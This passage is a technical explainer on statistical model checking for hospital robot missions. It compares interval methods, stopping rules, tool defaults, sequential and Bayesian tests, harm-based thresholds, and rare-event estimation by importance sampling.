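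The arithmetic behind the 75-second estimate of 0.950 fits only if all 29 runs succeeded, although the figure looks as if about one in twenty failed. If p were 0.9, the probability of 29 successes in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, just under 5%. With 28 runs it would be slightly over 5%. So after 29 successes the tool can exclude values of p below about 0.902. The remaining interval, from 0.902 to 1, is just under 0.1 wide, and its midpoint is 0.951. "0.950 ± 0.05" here means "at least 0.90", and the best single guess from the data would be well above 0.95.

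This calculation puts the entire 5% error on one side, whereas the two-sided Clopper–Pearson formula allows only 2.5% on each side, so it needs 0.9ⁿ to be at most 0.025, which takes 36 successes. The tool uses the two-sided limits when some runs fail, and nobody knows beforehand whether every run will succeed. Combining the two rules makes the total chance of error larger than 5%, as a calculation below shows, even though p can't be above 1 and so no error is possible on that side when every run succeeds.

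The "±" notation can also mislead when an estimate is close to 0. For the test with a nearly flat battery, Lestingi and colleagues report a success probability of 0.000 ± 0.05 after 29 runs, which looks like "at most 0.05". By the same arithmetic as before, 29 failures only exclude values above 0.098. If the success probability were 0.07, all 29 runs would still fail about 12% of the time. This made no difference in that test, because the robot couldn't have reached its charger, but a designer who estimated the probability of a harm this way would understate the upper limit by about half. When an estimate is close to 0 or 1, readers should use the two limits and the number of successes instead of the "±" form.

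Newer versions of the tool may need more runs in these cases. Uppaal's *Confidence Intervals* page lists 72 runs for probabilities at or below 0.05 with the same settings, and a maximum of 411 for probabilities near 0.5. If all 72 runs fail, the two-sided upper limit is just under 0.05, so the documented rule seems to require the interval limit farther from the observed share to be within 0.05 of it. That is stricter than the rule behind the published 29 runs.

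### Coverage and the failure of the textbook interval

For a fixed number of runs n, an analyst can compute a method's coverage at a given p exactly, without simulation. The analyst works out the interval for each possible number of successes k from 0 to n, then adds up the binomial probabilities of the values of k whose intervals contain p. A sound method's coverage is at least the confidence level at every p, but Budde and colleagues point out that many popular methods reach that level only on average over all values of p. The coverage of such a method may therefore be too low at the p of a particular mission.

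The interval in most introductory textbooks, often called the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve and the unknown p with p̂. Both substitutions are reasonable for large n and p near 0.5, but they fail badly for missions that nearly always succeed.

Suppose p is 0.98 and the designer makes 50 runs. With probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, all 50 succeed. Then p̂ is 1 and the square root is 0, so the interval runs from 1 to 1, which implies that success is certain and excludes the true p. Including the other, much rarer misses, the nominal 95% interval has a coverage of 63.5%. At the same p and n, the Clopper–Pearson interval has a coverage of 98.2%, and after 50 successes it runs from 0.929 to 1.

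Budde and colleagues plotted the coverage of several methods for 50 runs and a confidence level of 90%. The Wald interval's coverage fell below 90% for many values of p, while the Okamoto interval's stayed above 98% throughout. The Wald interval has several improved versions, such as the Wilson score interval, and some are nearly sound. The best of them, the Wilson interval with a continuity correction, had coverage below the confidence level only when that level was high and p was near 0 or 1, which is where a safety engineer is likely to use it.

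### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

The Clopper–Pearson guarantee holds only if the number of runs is chosen before the first run. By default, Uppaal checks the interval repeatedly and stops once it is narrow enough, so the guarantee does not apply.

If the analysis stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough, the results affect when it stops, because the interval's width depends on them. A lucky streak of successes makes p̂ too high and the interval narrow, so the analysis stops before later runs can correct the estimate. After an unlucky start the interval is wider, so the analysis continues and later runs can correct the estimate. With a fixed n, later runs could also correct for a lucky start.

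We can quantify this using the escort figures. Assume that the tool stops as soon as the interval is at most 0.1 wide and uses the one-sided limit only when no run has failed. These assumptions fit the published run counts. Suppose the true p is 0.9.

- With probability 0.9²⁹ = 4.7%, the first 29 runs all succeed. The tool stops and reports an interval from 0.902 to 1, which does not contain 0.9.
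- With probability 1.1%, exactly one of the first 29 runs fails and the next 25 all succeed. The interval then becomes narrow enough at run 54. It goes from 0.901 to just under 1, and again does not contain 0.9.

These two cases add up to 5.8%, so coverage at p = 0.9 is at most 94.2%. It must be somewhat lower, because in other analyses an excess of failures puts the whole interval below 0.9. In a test at 90% confidence and ε = 0.05, Budde and colleagues also found that this method's coverage drops below the nominal level for some p, but they don't quantify the drop.

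A shortfall of this size would rarely change a decision about a hospital mission, and a wrong compliance probability can matter far more. But a designer can remove the shortfall by changing one setting.

Other stopping rules can do much more damage. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove a result about computing fixed-n intervals forever. For any of the usual methods, including Clopper–Pearson, there are values of p for which at least one interval will miss p with probability 1, provided that δ is small enough. Someone free to choose when to stop could therefore always end on a wrong interval. Stopping at a set width does much less harm because it forces a stop after at most about 400 runs. A designer who checks the interval after every hundred runs and stops when the estimate clears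 the hospital's target is closer to the case where someone can stop at any time.

### What the tools do

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the available SMC tools, using versions and documentation current in late 2024. In ten tools, the user can specify the half-width and the program determines the number of runs. Only two of these had a sound default, and both used the inefficient Okamoto bound.

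| Default when the user specifies ε | Tools | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Okamoto bound | Plasma Lab, SBIP | Yes |
| Wald interval, stop when narrow | COSMOS, MultiVeSta | No |
| Student's t interval, stop when narrow | FIG, HYPEG, PRISM | No |
| Clopper–Pearson, stop when narrow | Uppaal SMC | No |
| Chen's adaptive method | SMC Storm, earlier versions of MODES | Not proven |

(Chen's method looked sound in every test, but nobody has proved that it is, and for many values of p it needs more runs than a Clopper–Pearson calculation made in advance.)

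The tools did better when the user specified the number of runs. Five of the eight then had a sound default, including Uppaal, which uses the Clopper–Pearson interval in that case. The hospital studies therefore used a good interval, but the rule they used to decide when to stop sampling was unsound.

According to its *Changelog*, Uppaal switched in April 2013 from the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, which gives the 738 runs, to the Clopper–Pearson interval. The new interval is better in every respect if n is fixed. Uppaal's documentation, in *Verifying Requirements*, still describes the method as conservative and as guaranteeing minimum coverage, which is true of the interval but not of the default procedure that uses it.

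The finding appears to still hold in 2026, since Uppaal's documentation describes the sequential procedure as the default and the changelog lists no later change of method. Uppaal's *Academic Licenses* page offers a special-purpose build from July 2026 based on a beta version from December 2023. Budde and colleagues implemented their own recommendations in MODES, however, and since version 3.1.281 it has computed the number of runs in advance from the Clopper–Pearson worst case.

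### Sound ways to choose the number of runs

The easiest solution is to set the number of runs, n, in advance. According to Uppaal's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries*, a query can include the number of runs, and the sequential procedure applies only if the user leaves it out. A designer who wants a half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence can request 410 runs, which guarantees both. For the escort with a limit of 40 seconds, this adds only 15 runs to the 395 the tool made. For the escort with a limit of 75 seconds, it raises the number of runs from 29 to 410, but the interval will be much narrower than requested. If all 410 runs succeed, the lower limit of the two-sided 95% interval is 0.991.

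A two-step method saves runs when p is far from 0.5. The designer uses part of the permitted error probability for a rough estimate from pilot runs, then calculates how many more runs are needed for the worst value of p consistent with that estimate. Suppose 95 of 100 pilot runs succeed. A 99% Clopper–Pearson interval then puts p above about 0.865. With the remaining 4% error probability, a half-width of 0.05 at p = 0.865 requires a little over 200 fresh runs. The total is just over 300, against about 400 for a single step, and the chance of an error in either step is at most 1% + 4% = 5%. The saving grows quickly as ε gets smaller, because the number of pilot runs stays the same.

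Another option is to keep the stopping rule and tighten the confidence level. In 2010 Jesse Frey showed how to calculate in advance a stricter level for each check, so that the whole procedure has the coverage the user wants. *Shortest fixed-width confidence intervals for a bounded parameter* (2025) describes the procedure's guarantees as conservative. Uppaal's documentation lists Frey's paper among its references. However, Budde and colleagues report that the stricter level becomes very hard to compute somewhere between 100 and 1,000 runs, and a half-width of 0.05 requires a number of runs in that range.

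Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which produce an interval after every run. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these intervals contain p at once, so an analyst can check the results as they arrive and stop at any time, for any reason, without weakening the guarantee.

One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a candidate value q, at odds that would be fair if q were the true probability. The gambler starts with one unit of money and places each bet using a prediction based on the runs so far. If q is the true probability, the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that their actual wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The program therefore discards every q against which the gambler's wealth has reached 1/δ, which is 20 units for 95% confidence, and the remaining values form the interval.

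If the gambler starts with no opinion about p (a flat Beta distribution), the wealth after k successes in n runs is

1 / [(n + 1) C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

When every run succeeds, this reduces to 1/[(n + 1)qⁿ]. For q = 0.9, it first exceeds 20 at n = 69. The table compares the number of runs required by this sequence and by the other methods, at 95% confidence and a half-width of 0.05.

| Method | Runs if all succeed | Runs if half succeed | Sound |
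|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, stop when narrow (hospital studies) | 29 | about 400 | No |
| Confidence sequence, flat start | 69 | about 1,260 | Yes |
| Clopper–Pearson, n fixed in advance | about 400 | about 400 | Yes |
| Okamoto | 738 | 738 | Yes |

The confidence sequence suits missions that the designer expects to succeed nearly always, but it needs many runs for other missions. Tighter sequences exist, but any sequence that is valid at every moment is somewhat wider than an interval computed for a fixed number of runs. Kueffner and colleagues report needing 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best tools, but on a different problem, in which the model's transition probabilities are unknown and the program has to estimate each one from samples. They also found that most earlier work on that problem had reused the full confidence level at every check, which invalidated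 its proofs.

All of these methods estimate p to within a chosen distance. If you only need to know whether p exceeds some required value, a sequential test usually needs fewer runs. If p is very small, an absolute half-width such as 0.05 is too wide to be useful. The next two sections cover these cases.

### Intervals for averages

Average peak fatigue and average battery charge need different formulas because each run now gives a number instead of a yes or a no. Uppaal uses the Student's t interval,

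x̄ ± t · s/√n,

where x̄ is the average over the runs, s is their standard deviation, and t is a constant that is close to 1.96 for large n at 95% confidence. PRISM's manual gives the same formula, and turns it round to get the number of runs for a desired half-width w as t²s²/w². In the doctor–patient mission, Lestingi and colleagues used Uppaal to estimate the patient's average peak fatigue at 0.266 ± 0.014.

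The t interval is exact if the values follow a normal distribution and approximately right if n is large. How large n must be depends on the distribution, and it may be impossible to tell from the sample whether n is large enough. Budde and colleagues constructed an example in which one outcome, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, accounts for almost all of the average. They repeatedly made sets of 500 runs and computed a nominal 95% interval from each set using the normal distribution, which gives nearly the same interval as the t distribution at this sample size. The intervals contained the true average only about 39% of the time.

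If a rare outcome has probability 0.001 in each run, the probability that 500 runs include no case of it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. The observed values are then nearly identical, so s is close to 0 and the interval is very narrow and far too low. This problem can arise in a mission where, say, the robot very occasionally blocks a corridor for hours and otherwise causes no delay.

Most models are less extreme. Budde and colleagues also tested the methods on 44 benchmark instances, repeating each analysis 5,000 times at a 95% confidence level. For the methods with a fixed sample size, they used 1,000 runs per analysis.

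| Method | Lowest coverage | Average coverage | Instances clearly below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal interval | 0.908 | 0.946 | 10 |
| Student's t | 0.902 | 0.947 | 9 |
| Normal interval, stop when narrow | 0.723 | 0.937 | 16 |
| Hoeffding | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0 |

Peak fatigue lies between 0 and 1 and is probably not dominated by one rare outcome, so the t intervals in the hospital studies are likely to be about right. But this is a judgement about the model that computing a t interval doesn't test. Stopping when the interval is narrow works much worse for averages than for probabilities. In one benchmark, it produced a wrong interval more than a quarter of the time.

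The two methods with no shortfall need limits a and b that the variable can never go beyond. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the half-width

ε = (b − a) √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

which is the Okamoto formula stretched to the range of the variable. For fatigue the range is 1, so a guaranteed half-width of 0.014 would take 9,411 runs. With 400 runs the half-width is 0.068.

The bound requires many more runs when the range of possible values is wide. Suppose the designer wants the average completion time of a mission, counting runs that are still unfinished after 400 seconds as 400. The range is then 400 seconds, and 738 runs give a half-width of 20 seconds. Reducing the half-width to 1 second takes about 295,000 runs. If the completion times had a standard deviation of 50 seconds, a t interval from the same 738 runs would have a half-width of less than 4 seconds, but it would not have the bound's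 guarantee.

Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which SMC tools had not used before. It concerns the whole distribution of the variable. For every threshold x, compare the share of runs with a value of at most x with the true probability of such a value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is no more than

ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

for all thresholds at once.

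The interval for the average runs from the lowest to the highest average among the distributions that remain possible. The lower limit is the sample mean after replacing the largest values, up to a fraction ε of all runs, with a. The upper limit is the mean after replacing the same fraction of runs, starting from the smallest values, with b. For example, if 400 runs all gave a peak fatigue very close to 0.27 and ε is 0.068, the lower limit is 0.27 × 0.932 = 0.252 and the upper limit is 0.252 + 0.068 = 0.320. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval twice as wide from the same runs, 0.202 to 0.338.

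The DKW interval always lies inside Hoeffding's and is narrower by at most a factor of two. In a separate test on the 44 benchmarks, with 500,000 runs each, it was narrower by a factor of 1.72 on average. The designer can't count on this gain when choosing n in advance, because it depends on the results. Budde and colleagues therefore recommend Hoeffding's formula when the user specifies the half-width and DKW when the user specifies the number of runs.

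For either method, the limits have to come from the model. If the designer sets b to the largest value in the sample, the guarantee no longer holds, because other runs could produce larger values. Fatigue and battery charge have natural limits. If a time limit caps the mission at c steps, a quantity that accumulates over the mission cannot exceed c + 1 times the most it can gain in one step.

If a mission can run indefinitely, its average completion time may have no usable upper limit, because no statistical method can give a sound upper limit for the average of an unbounded variable from samples alone. Budde and colleagues prove that a sound interval exists in principle for finite models, since very long runs are very improbable. However, for a model with just five states, the construction already involves a bound of more than 100 million episodes of five steps each. A lower limit is still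 practical, and they get it from DKW by setting the largest values to zero. In their tests, ten times as many runs brought this limit about 2.6 times closer to the true average. A designer can then say that patients wait at least a certain number of minutes on average, but hospitals usually worry about how long the average wait could be.

DKW can also bound the error in the estimated success probability at all time limits together. Uppaal can plot this estimate against the time limit, but according to its documentation, the confidence holds for only one point at a time. Someone who reads off the estimates for 300, 350 and 400 seconds therefore has three chances of an error. If DKW is applied to the completion times from 738 runs, each simulated up to the longest limit of interest, every estimate on the curve is within 0.05 of its true value at 95% confidence. The Okamoto bound requires the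 same number of runs for a single limit, so DKW is useful to a designer who hasn't yet settled on a deadline.

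## Deciding whether a mission meets a required probability

A hospital considering a robot escort may need to know only whether the mission succeeds often enough to go ahead, not the value of p to two decimal places. The designer therefore sets a required probability π, say 0.90, and asks whether p is at least π.

This changes how many runs are worth making. If p is 0.50, a few dozen runs are enough to settle the question, although the estimate of p remains quite uncertain. If p is 0.901, even 10,000 runs would probably not settle it. In PRISM, interval methods work both for queries that ask for the value of p and those that compare p with a bound, while the sequential test described below works only for the second kind.

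### Three verdicts from an interval

A designer who already has a sound interval for p, such as a Clopper–Pearson interval from a fixed number of runs, can simply compare it with π. Budde and colleagues point out that any sound interval gives a sound test in this way, provided that the test has three possible answers:

- yes, if the lower end of the interval is above π;
- no, if the upper end is below π;
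- undecided, if π lies inside the interval.

In the short hospital escort with a limit of 53 seconds, the estimated probability was 0.859 ± 0.05, giving an interval from 0.809 to 0.909. If the hospital requires 0.85, the result is inconclusive because the interval includes values on both sides of 0.85, even though the estimate itself is above it. From the same interval, the hospital could conclude that the mission meets a requirement of 0.80 but not one of 0.92.

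"Not shown to pass" and "shown to fail" call for different responses. A mission that fails the requirement needs a new design, perhaps a faster robot or a later deadline. An undecided mission may need only more runs. If the true p is 0.859, the half-width has to shrink to about 0.009 before the interval is likely to clear 0.85, which takes roughly 5,700 runs instead of 199. At the speed of the published analysis, that is about an hour and a half of computing. (As before, the designer has to fix the new number of runs in advance or use a confidence sequence.)

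A rule with only two labels must count each undecided case as a failure or a pass. Counting these cases as failures is cautious but rejects good missions, while counting them as passes approves missions based on too few runs. Classifier training, covered later, uses a two-label rule of this kind.

With a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, the rule wrongly accepts a mission at most 2.5% of the time, rather than 5%, because a wrong acceptance requires the whole interval to lie above p. A designer who worries only about wrong acceptance can instead use a one-sided 95% lower limit, which allows the full 5% error on that side.

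### Wald's sequential test

The interval rule estimates the probability and then compares it with π. If only the comparison matters, a test that examines the evidence after every run usually finishes sooner. Abraham Wald published such a test, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Younes and Simmons brought it into model checking in 2002, and *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) describes it as the traditional choice.

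The designer first picks one value on each side of π, such as p₀ = 0.92 and p₁ = 0.88 for a π of 0.90. The test then decides between "p is at least 0.92" and "p is at most 0.88". The values in between form the indifference region, where the designer is willing to accept either answer. The designer also chooses α, the tolerated probability of rejecting a mission with p of 0.92 or more, and β, the tolerated probability of accepting one with p of 0.88 or less. Both error rates are 5% here.

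After s successes and f failures, the program computes how much more likely these results are if p is 0.92 than if it is 0.88:

Λ = (0.92/0.88)ˢ × (0.08/0.12)ᶠ.

The test accepts the mission when Λ reaches (1 − α)/β, which is 19, and rejects it when Λ falls to α/(1 − β), which is 1/19. Otherwise, it simulates another run.

The reason for the number 19 is simple. Every sequence of runs that ends in acceptance is at least 19 times as likely under 0.92 as under 0.88. Adding up all such sequences, the probability of acceptance at 0.88 is at most 1/19 of the probability at 0.92, and so at most 5.3%. This is slightly more than the 5% requested, because Wald's boundaries are approximations. He also proved that the two error probabilities together don't exceed α + β. In practice both are usually lower than requested. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking: An Overview*, give an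 example from Younes's thesis with requested rates of 20% and 10%, where 10,000 simulated tests gave error rates of about 17.5% and 8.2%. (Anyone who programs the test from that overview should note that it prints the two verdicts the wrong way round.)

### A worked case

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Each success adds ln(0.92/0.88) = 0.0445 to the running total, each failure subtracts 0.4055, and the boundaries are at +2.944 and −2.944. So 67 straight successes lead to acceptance, and 8 straight failures lead to rejection. A failure changes the total much more than a success does because failures are rare under both hypotheses, but 1.5 times as frequent under one (12%) as under the other (8%).

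Now suppose that runs 12, 40 and 75 fail and all the others succeed:

| After run | Successes | Failures | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.489 |
| 12 | 11 | 1 | 0.084 |
| 39 | 38 | 1 | 1.284 |
| 40 | 38 | 2 | 0.878 |
| 74 | 72 | 2 | 2.390 |
| 75 | 72 | 3 | 1.984 |
| 96 | 93 | 3 | 2.918 |
| 97 | 94 | 3 | 2.962 |

The total passes 2.944 at run 97, and the test accepts the mission. Each failure cancels slightly more than nine successes, so it delays acceptance by about ten runs. The test accepts at run 67 with no failures, run 77 with one, run 87 with two and run 97 with three. A mission with 43 successes and 12 failures after 55 runs would have a total of −2.954, below the lower boundary.

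The designer shouldn't report 94/97, or 97%, as an estimate of p, because the results themselves determined when the test stopped.

### Inside the indifference region

The next table gives the probability of acceptance and the average number of runs for several values of p, calculated with Wald's approximate formulas. The true averages are slightly higher because the last run usually takes the total a little past the boundary.

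| True p | Probability of acceptance | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | almost 1 | 83 |
| 0.95 | almost 1 | 134 |
| 0.92 | 0.95 | 313 |
| 0.90 | 0.46 | 475 |
| 0.88 | 0.05 | 278 |
| 0.80 | almost 0 | 65 |

At p = 0.90, the test is about equally likely to give either verdict, and it takes longest to finish. The evidence from successes and failures nearly cancels out, so the total drifts until it happens to cross a boundary. It eventually does so with probability 1, but the number of runs has no upper limit. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 600 for the same error rates. At p = 0.90, more than a quarter of sequential tests would need more than that, even though their average is lower. A designer with limited time can set a maximum number of runs and call the mission undecided if the test reaches it without a verdict. This doesn't increase either error probability,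 since it only removes verdicts that the test would have given later.

Zuliani (2014), in *Statistical Model Checking for Biological Applications*, notes that the number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the region's width. Testing 0.91 against 0.89 raises the average number of runs at the most difficult value of p from about 480 to about 1,940.

The error rates apply only outside the region, so acceptance in the worked case is good evidence that p is above 0.88. It is not comparably good evidence that p is above 0.90, because a mission with p = 0.89 would pass about one time in six. Budde and colleagues consider the SPRT sound as long as the region is understood to play the same role as the half-width of an interval. If the hospital treats 0.90 as a strict minimum, the designer should put the whole region above it, for example by testing 0.94 against 0.90. Missions between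 these values may then fail the test even though they meet the requirement.

A sequential test can also bound the error for every p if it is allowed to return "undecided". Younes presented such a method in *Error control for probabilistic model checking* (2006). One way to do this is to run two tests on the same simulations, one of 0.94 against 0.90 and one of 0.90 against 0.86. The result is yes if both tests accept, no if both reject, and undecided otherwise. A wrong yes then requires an error by the first test, and a wrong no requires an error by the second, however close p is to 0.90.

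Zuliani also describes an algorithm by Koh and colleagues that adjusts the indifference region as it runs, so the user doesn't have to specify one. If time runs out, the algorithm returns a p-value for each hypothesis, and the user chooses between them.

### Bayesian statistical model checking

In Bayesian SMC, the designer starts with a prior for p and updates it with the results of the runs to get a posterior distribution. The prior is usually a Beta distribution because it is easy to update. After s successes and f failures, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + s, b + f) posterior. A flat prior, which treats all values of p as equally plausible, is Beta(1, 1), so the posterior is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), as *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty* (2017) sets out. The designer can then use the posterior to calculate the probability that p is at least π.

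Most Bayesian model checkers decide using the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the observed runs if p ≥ π divided by their probability if p < π. Each is an average over the values of p on that side of π, weighted by the prior. Equivalently, the Bayes factor is the posterior odds that p ≥ π divided by the prior odds. Zuliani reports that Jha and colleagues introduced the sequential version of this test to SMC in 2009, and that the SPRT is the special case in which p can take only two values, with equal prior probability.

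*Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\** (Das and Prabhakar, 2022) applies the method to robots that move at random on a grid and must avoid collisions. The test accepts when the Bayes factor reaches 1/β and rejects when it falls to α. Das and Prabhakar report that the test needed fewer samples and less time than the SPRT at the same confidence level, and that it needs no indifference region for non-nested properties.

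However, the two confidence levels are different quantities. Das and Prabhakar treat p as random in their proof, so their error bounds are averages over the prior. With π = 0.90, a flat prior and β = 5%, a program that checks the Bayes factor after every run can accept after eleven straight successes, compared with 67 for the SPRT above. A mission with p = 0.88 produces eleven straight successes 24% of the time, so the probability of wrongly accepting it is at least 24%.

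The 5% bound still holds on average, because a flat prior places most unacceptable missions far below 0.88, where eleven straight successes are very unlikely. If real candidate missions tend to be close to the requirement, as is likely after a few rounds of redesign, the average is misleading. At least part of the reported reduction in runs probably comes from this weaker guarantee.

The Bayes factor also differs from the posterior probability. After those eleven successes, the Bayes factor is about 23, but the posterior probability that p ≥ 0.90 is only 72%, because its probability under the flat prior was just 10%. A designer who wants to be 95% sure, given the prior, should set the threshold on the posterior probability. Reaching that threshold takes 28 straight successes.

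### Two priors, one sample

Suppose 19 of 20 runs succeed and π is again 0.90. One designer uses a flat prior. Another has seen an earlier version of the model succeed in 15 runs and fail in 3, considers it comparable, and so starts from Beta(16, 4).

| | Flat prior | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that p ≥ 0.90 before the runs | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| The same after 19 successes in 20 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
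| Bayes factor after 19 in 20 | 15.7 | 4.2 |
| Probability that p ≥ 0.90 after 190 successes in 200 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The two designers begin with almost the same opinion about whether the mission meets the requirement, but after 20 runs the one with the flat prior thinks it probably does and the one with the informed prior thinks it probably doesn't. They disagree because their priors distribute the probability below 0.90 differently. The flat prior spreads it over values such as 0.3 and 0.5, which 19 successes in 20 runs make very unlikely. The informed prior concentrates it around 0.8, where 19 successes are not very surprising. After 200 runs the designers almost agree.

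Das and Prabhakar respond to the common complaint about priors by reporting that different priors had only a minor effect on verification time. This finding doesn't show that the verdict is insensitive to the prior when the sample is small.

### Choosing between the methods

For most hospital missions, the interval rule seems the best default. Simulated runs are quick, the interval remains useful if the hospital later changes π, and readers can see how close the result was. The SPRT is better when each run is slow or when a designer has to screen many missions, most of which are clearly good or clearly bad. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average when p equals p₀ or p₁. But the SPRT's result applies only to the values of p₀ and p₁ the designer chose.

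Bayesian SMC is attractive when there is real prior information and too few runs are feasible to outweigh it. *SReach* (2014), which describes a checker for stochastic hybrid systems, argues more broadly that Bayes factors can provide evidence for a hypothesis instead of merely failing to reject it, and that they take account of model uncertainty. The first advantage matters less here because the SPRT also gives evidence for either hypothesis. The second depends on what the prior covers. A prior on p alone describes uncertainty about the output of one fixed model, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the model's compliance probability is wrong.

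For the same reason, a nurse's experience that real escorts arrive on time 95% of the time is not directly a prior for p, which is a property of the model. If the simulation results conflict with the nurse's experience, the designer should probably look for a mistake in the model. Combining the two into one posterior would hide the conflict.

### Setting the numbers from the harm

In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, also from 1945, Wald lets the investigator choose what risks of a wrong decision to accept. Many analysts set every such risk at 5% out of habit. The consequences of the decision are a better guide, and a rough calculation is often enough.

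The first step is to choose π, the required probability. Suppose each successful escort gains the hospital 1 unit, each unsuccessful one loses it 9 units in missed appointments and staff time, and not using the robot is worth 0. If p is the probability that an escort succeeds, using the robot is worthwhile when p × 1 > (1 − p) × 9, that is, when p > 0.90, so π = 0.90. If an unsuccessful escort lost 19 units, π would be 0.95. The loss depends on the property, so a property about patients arriving late should not have the same π as one about patients collapsing. For serious harm, π may be so close to 1 that these tests need an impractical number of runs.

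The acceptable error rates depend on how long each mistake would last. With the same costs, a mission with p = 0.88 loses 200 units per 1,000 escorts, and one with p = 0.92 gains 200. Suppose the hospital makes 100 escorts a week. If it wrongly rejects the good mission, it loses 20 units while the designers spend a week revising it. If it wrongly accepts the bad one and nobody notices for 50 weeks, it loses 1,000 units.

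If the two values of p were equally plausible at the start, there is still a 1 in 20 chance that p is 0.88 when the SPRT reaches its usual boundary of 19. Accepting then risks an expected loss of 1,000/20 = 50 units to avoid an expected loss of 19, so the test has stopped too early. The boundary should be at least 50. Setting β to 1% and α to 10% puts it at 90. The test then needs 102 straight successes to accept or 6 straight failures to reject, and its average length for a mission with p = 0.92 rises from about 310 runs to about 450. The extra runs take a few more minutes of computing and make the risk to patients much smaller.

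The indifference region should cover the values of p for which a wrong decision would do little harm. At p = 0.899 the hospital would lose only 10 units per 1,000 escorts, so distinguishing this mission from one at 0.901 isn't worth thousands of runs. If 0.90 is a legal or contractual minimum, that argument doesn't apply, and the region should lie above π.

A narrow region is also pointless if the model isn't accurate enough to justify it. In the earlier example of a patient who must obey four instructions in a row, a compliance probability of 0.98 gives a success probability of 0.92, and 0.97 gives 0.89. The designer may have guessed the compliance probability, and an error of one percentage point in it moves p most of the way across the region between 0.88 and 0.92.

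## Estimating rare and harmful outcomes

A few hundred runs are usually enough to judge whether a mission is punctual, because late runs are common, but injuries should be very rare. If a hospital makes 5,000 escorts a year and will accept one serious injury in 200 years, the robot may seriously injure a patient in at most one escort in a million. An analysis with 400 runs would almost certainly contain no serious injury, whether the mission met this target or caused serious injuries at a hundred times the accepted rate.

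### The zero-failure bound

Let h be the probability that a run ends in the harm. If the runs are independent, n of them all end without harm with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for h is the value at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − h) = −2.996. For small h, ln(1 − h) is almost exactly −h, so the upper limit is about 3/n. (This puts the whole 5% error on one side. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval has an upper limit of about 3.7/n.)

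So 400 clean runs only show that h is below about 0.0075, or one in 133. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes 3 million clean runs. In one of the short hospital escorts, Uppaal made 395 runs in 4.3 minutes, or 0.65 seconds per run. At that speed, 3 million runs would take about 22 days.

The mission also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. If h is exactly one in a million, 95% of analyses with 3 million runs will contain at least one harmful run. Even if h is one in ten million, about a quarter will. A single harmful run raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n. The designer can't keep adding clean runs until the limit is low enough, because the stopping point would then depend on the results.

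### Absolute and relative error

Sometimes a designer needs an estimate of h and not just an upper limit, for example to compare two robots. A half-width of 0.05 is an absolute error, so it stays the same however small h is. If h is 0.001, an interval of ± 0.05 runs from 0 to 0.051. For a hospital with 100 escorts a week, that range runs from no injuries to about five a week, when the true rate is one every ten weeks.

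For rare events it makes more sense to state the error as a fraction of h. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, give the number of runs for a half-width of β times h. At 95% confidence it is

n ≥ (1.96²/β²) × (1 − h)/h.

For β = 10% and small h, this means that the designer needs about 384 harmful runs, however long it takes to collect them.

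| Probability of harm h | Clean runs to show that it is no higher | Time | Runs to estimate it within 10% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 19 s | 3,457 | 37 min |
| 0.01 | 299 | 3 min | 38,032 | 7 hours |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 32 min | 384,000 | 3 days |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 22 days | 384 million | 8 years |

(The formula uses the normal approximation, which is reasonable with 384 harmful runs. The Okamoto bound ignores the size of h, and would ask for 184 trillion runs in the last row.)

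Runs are independent, so a hundred processors would cut the eight years to about a month. But many harms are much rarer than one in a million. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) gives a range of 10⁻³ to 10⁻²⁰ or lower for the failure probability of highly reliable systems. It also notes that rarity is no obstacle to exact model checking, which is limited by the number of states. If a designer can describe the harm in a small separate model, for instance one with a few coarse levels of fatigue, checking that model exactly may be easier than any kind of sampling.

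### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the harm common in the simulation by increasing the probabilities of the steps that lead to it, then corrects for this by weighting each run. A run's weight is its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the changed one. The estimated probability of harm is the sum of the harmful runs' weights divided by the total number of runs.

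Suppose a patient is walking towards a staircase and the robot tells them to stop three times. They fall only if they ignore all three instructions, and they ignore each one with probability 0.01, independently of the others. Then h is 0.01³, or one in a million. Importance sampling works like this:

1. The designer raises the probability of ignoring an instruction from 0.01 to 0.5.
2. The program makes 1,000 runs. About one in eight should end in a fall. Say 130 do.
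3. Each fall gets the weight 0.01³/0.5³ = 0.000008.
4. The estimate is 130 × 0.000008/1,000, or 1.04 in a million.

About 2,700 runs of this kind give a half-width of 10%. That takes half an hour, compared with eight years for ordinary sampling.

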